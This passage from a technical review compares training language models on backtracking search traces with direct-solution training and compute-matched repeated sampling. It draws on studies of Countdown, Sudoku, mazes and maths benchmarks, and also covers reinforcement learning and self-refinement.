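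A fairer test lets the direct model spend the computation it saves on more attempts. Counting tokens is not quite enough, because every new token also has to take account of all the earlier ones, so tokens late in a long trace cost more. For a model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens, Qin and colleagues estimate the cost as

cost = *L* × [*c* × *T* + *d* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2]

Here *c* is the fixed work per token in each layer, and *d* is the length of the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Their Countdown models have 17 million parameters, with *L* = 8, *d* = 512 and *c* of about 2.23 million. Suppose that a direct solution takes 256 tokens:

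| Output | Fixed work (billion operations) | Work on earlier tokens (billion) | Total (billion) | Direct attempts for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution, 256 tokens | 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Search trace, 1,024 tokens | 18.3 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 4.3 |
| Search trace, 4,096 tokens | 73.0 | 34.4 | 107.4 | 22.9 |

By token count alone, the longest search trace would be worth 16 direct attempts. By computation, it is worth almost 23.

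More attempts help only if somebody can tell which one is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 10% and 23 attempts, the formula gives 91%. Without a checker, picking one attempt at random still gives 10%. The formula also overestimates success when some puzzles are harder for the model than others. If the model has a 20% chance on half of the puzzles and no chance on the rest, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average, but 23 attempts solve only about half of the puzzles.

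Countdown solutions are easy to check by redoing the arithmetic. Programming solutions are also easy to check when there are good tests, but answers to most questions are not. The usual substitute is a majority vote among several attempts, but this does not work for Countdown, where one puzzle may have several correct solutions. When Qin and colleagues tried voting, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt.

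### Countdown favours direct solutions, Sudoku favours search

Qin and colleagues used 500,000 Countdown puzzles. Depth-first search solved 57% of them, and the direct model trained only on solutions to that 57%, so it lacked the extra solutions that Gandhi and colleagues' direct model had. The researchers tested both models on 200 new puzzles. The backtracking model wrote one trace of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The direct model made as many attempts as the same amount of computation allowed, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

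The direct model was more accurate than the backtracking model at every budget. Its accuracy rose steadily each time the budget doubled, while the backtracking model gained less and less from longer traces. At 4,096 tokens, the backtracking model solved 102 of the 200 puzzles, or 51%, almost the same share as the search model in *Stream of Search*. The advantage of search in the earlier experiment therefore seems to have depended on giving the direct model only one attempt.

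On Sudoku, the result was reversed. The puzzles were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. A program that combined seven common human strategies with depth-first guessing solved 98% of a collection of three million. Models with 38 million parameters trained either on the program's full records, including backtracking, or on the solutions alone. The model trained on the full records was more accurate at every budget, though its lead shrank as the budget grew.

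Differences in depth could explain the reversal. A Countdown solution with four numbers takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku grid has about 60 cells to fill. Suppose every choice has two options, one of which is right. A solver that guesses and can't backtrack needs an average of 8 attempts to get three choices right, but 4,096 for twelve. A solver that detects each mistake immediately and backtracks needs at most 6 moves for three choices and 24 for twelve. Real solvers detect mistakes later. In Qin and colleagues' Sudoku example, the program fills in dozens of cells after a wrong guess before it finds a cell with no possible digit.

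The researchers tested this explanation by changing the depth of both puzzles. In stacked Countdown, the player solves two puzzles in a row, such as making 31 from 22, 77, 24 and 48, and then 96 from 31, 12, 36 and 35. On these puzzles, the direct model's lead shrank considerably, and at some budgets the backtracking model did better. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku grid, the larger backtracking model's lead shrank, but the results for a 17-million-parameter model were unclear.

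The two puzzles also differ in the quality of the search program. The Countdown program succeeds 57% of the time and the Sudoku program 98%, so a model has less to gain from imitating the Countdown program. The effect of model size is consistent with this explanation. From 3 million to 144 million parameters, the backtracking model did not improve on Countdown but the direct model did, and both improved on Sudoku. But program quality probably doesn't explain the results on stacked Countdown, where the puzzles became deeper and there is no reason to think the search program improved.

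### Two costs of copying a search program

Qin and colleagues offer two reasons why training on search traces can hurt. One is that the model copies the program's inefficient searches. On puzzles that took the program many wrong tries, the backtracking model also tended to make many. The direct model had never seen the program's search order, and it needed at most ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve. To make the backtracking model less dependent on one program, the researchers trained another version on a mixture of 32 search strategies. This version did better than the original backtracking model but worse than the direct model.

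The other reason is that full traces make the model write out steps it could do internally. The researchers trained another version on search traces with one step left out, so it had to look one move ahead without writing that move down. This version solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and came close to the direct model. According to the paper, it solved every puzzle the original did and more, but the paper's table shows that it gained 41 puzzles and lost 19. The net gain is still unlikely to be due to chance.

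This second result helps in interpreting work on reasoning models. The researchers cut some of the text from the traces but kept the search, and accuracy rose. A model can therefore benefit from shorter traces even if it doesn't benefit from less backtracking.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models on the same puzzles with reinforcement learning, using the group-relative method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The backtracking model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the original search program. Its mistakes also resembled the program's less closely than before.

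Reinforcement learning improved the direct model differently, by making it reliable on puzzles that it could already solve at least once in 64 attempts. It now solved 42.5% of the puzzles on a single attempt, according to the paper. (The paper also gives this as 82 of 200, which would be 41%.) But its attempts became so similar that making more of them hardly helped.

At the same budget, the backtracking model was about as accurate after this training as the direct model had been before it. Backtracking was thus not clearly better on Countdown, but it became the better starting point for further training when the budget is large.

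Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, found a similar interaction in larger models that had already learned from ordinary text. They briefly trained each model on artificial traces with a fixed number of backtracks, followed by reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc-1D, in which the model infers a rule that changes one row of numbers into another. These are the accuracies on a single attempt, in per cent:

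| Puzzle | Model | No backtracks | One | Two (five for Sudoku) | Three (ten for Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
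| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

All three models did best with no backtracks on Arc-1D, one on Countdown and at least five on Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking in the example traces. The newer Qwen3.5-2B also did best on Countdown with one backtrack, scoring 47.6% compared with 35.2% without any. The two zeros for Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku suggest that training sometimes failed, so the exact best number is less certain than the general pattern. The scores also come from single attempts of unequal length, which puts the models without backtracks at a disadvantage.

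### Marking mistakes without copying them

If search traces teach a model to make mistakes before fixing them, it might be better to teach it only to recognise mistakes. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this by adding training examples that contain the correct start of a solution, one wrong step and then a special token that means "go back". For the target 62 and the numbers 2, 39, 45 and 10, one example begins correctly with 45 − 39 = 6 and then adds 39 + 6, although 39 has already been used. Training skips the wrong step, so the model learns to flag the error without learning to make it.

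When the trained model solves a puzzle, a program samples *N* continuations and sets aside those that the model has flagged. In the full method, it takes some of the flagged ones back a step and tries again. It then submits the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. Llama-3.2-1B had these results on new puzzles:

| Training | How the model solves the puzzle | Accuracy (%) |
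|---|---|---|
| Direct solutions | One attempt | 28.6 |
| Direct solutions and marked mistakes | One attempt | 28.9 |
| Direct solutions and marked mistakes | 32 samples, no going back | 70.7 |
| Direct solutions and marked mistakes | 32 samples, going back once | 73.5 |

Yang and colleagues present this as a gain of more than 40 points over training on direct solutions, but backtracking contributed only about 3 of those points. Nearly all of the rest came from sampling many candidates and selecting among them, with the learned flag helping to filter out bad ones. The gain seems to contradict Qin and colleagues' Countdown result, but the experiment does not include the method that did best in their comparison, a direct model with 32 attempts and a program that checks the arithmetic.

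Yang and colleagues tried using a learned judge to choose among attempts, but it was a poor checker. Accuracy fell from 41.3% with 8 attempts to 25.6% with 32, below that of a single attempt, because the larger set contained more wrong answers that the judge could select by mistake.

The later version of the paper adds mazes, where marked mistakes helped even without sampling. On 30-by-30 grids, a model trained on direct paths found the right path 50.8% of the time. A model trained with marked mistakes found it 83.0% of the time on a single attempt and wrote fewer tokens. A model trained on complete search traces reached 88.1%, but used an average of 7,953 tokens, compared with 239. A maze requires many more moves than Countdown, so this result may be another effect of depth.

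Yang and colleagues also trained the models on correct solutions that their search method had found. After three rounds, Llama-3.2-1B solved 79.6% of the Countdown puzzles on a single attempt, in 34 tokens on average and without writing out any search. Their description doesn't make it entirely clear whether the practice puzzles were separate from the test puzzles. If they were, this is a good example of a model that needs search to find solutions during training but doesn't have to write it out afterwards.

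### Reflection against repeated sampling

Methods can also be compared at equal token counts on ordinary mathematics problems. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with repeated sampling, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. Repeated sampling needs no checker here, because correct solutions to these problems usually end in the same number or formula. Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For each method, Mirzaei counted every token the model wrote, including critiques and failed drafts, and gave repeated sampling the same number of tokens.

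No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse, though only two of these results held after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. All ten involved a model inspecting its own answers. In Self-Refine, for example, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 73.0% with repeated sampling, using the same number of tokens.

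Self-Refine also had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, despite using about five to six times as many tokens. Its critiques either changed nothing or spoiled as many answers as they fixed. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that most checks after the first answer only confirm it.

One comparison isolates the model's judgement. The model wrote eight answers and then either picked the best one itself or left the choice to a vote (accuracy in per cent):

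| Model | GSM8K, model picks | GSM8K, vote | MATH-500, model picks | MATH-500, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.3 | 79.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0 | 89.3 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The gap nearly disappears in the largest model, mainly because its choice agrees with the vote more often. When the two disagreed and one was right, the model's choice was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500.

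Mirzaei's experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points, so some methods may have small benefits that it missed. Its limit of 1,024 tokens per response also affected the results. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished with the 7-billion-parameter model, picking the best of eight answers scored 2.7 points higher than repeated sampling with equal compute. The more important limitation for backtracking is that the experiment tested chat models prompted to review a finished answer, so the study provides little evidence about models that have learned to abandon a bad approach halfway through.

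### From puzzles to large models

Qin and colleagues' models are thousands of times smaller than large reasoning models, and each was trained on only one puzzle. They also backtrack in a program's fixed order, whereas a reasoning model can drop an approach that looks unpromising and choose the next one for a reason. The finding that copied search traces lock a model into a poor strategy may therefore not apply to models that developed their search through reinforcement learning. The effect of depth is more likely to apply to large reasoning models, since Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But nobody knows how to measure the depth of a competition problem in advance, so predicting which problems should benefit from backtracking is hard.

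*Failing to Explore* (2026) gives a short proof, for two kinds of search task, that the best possible single search does at least as well as several parallel searches with the same total number of steps, because it could visit everything they visit. Backtracking's loss on Countdown therefore doesn't reflect a limit on what one long search can do. If parallel attempts win, either the model is searching badly or the longer trace takes more computation per step.

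On some tasks, one long reasoning trace uses computation far more efficiently than many short ones. *Let Me Think!* (2025) found this when testing whether models can tell if two points in a network are connected. Once the traces were long enough, though, running more attempts in parallel became the better use of computation.

Large models also have trouble using their earlier attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models think much less when their previous solutions are in the prompt, and sometimes repeat them word for word. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions, despite being told each time that the answer was wrong. In independent attempts, the model can't see its earlier solutions, so it can't copy them. Such repetition could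 also weaken backtracking within a trace, but the experiment tested complete solutions, and a model that backtracks has only part of one to repeat.
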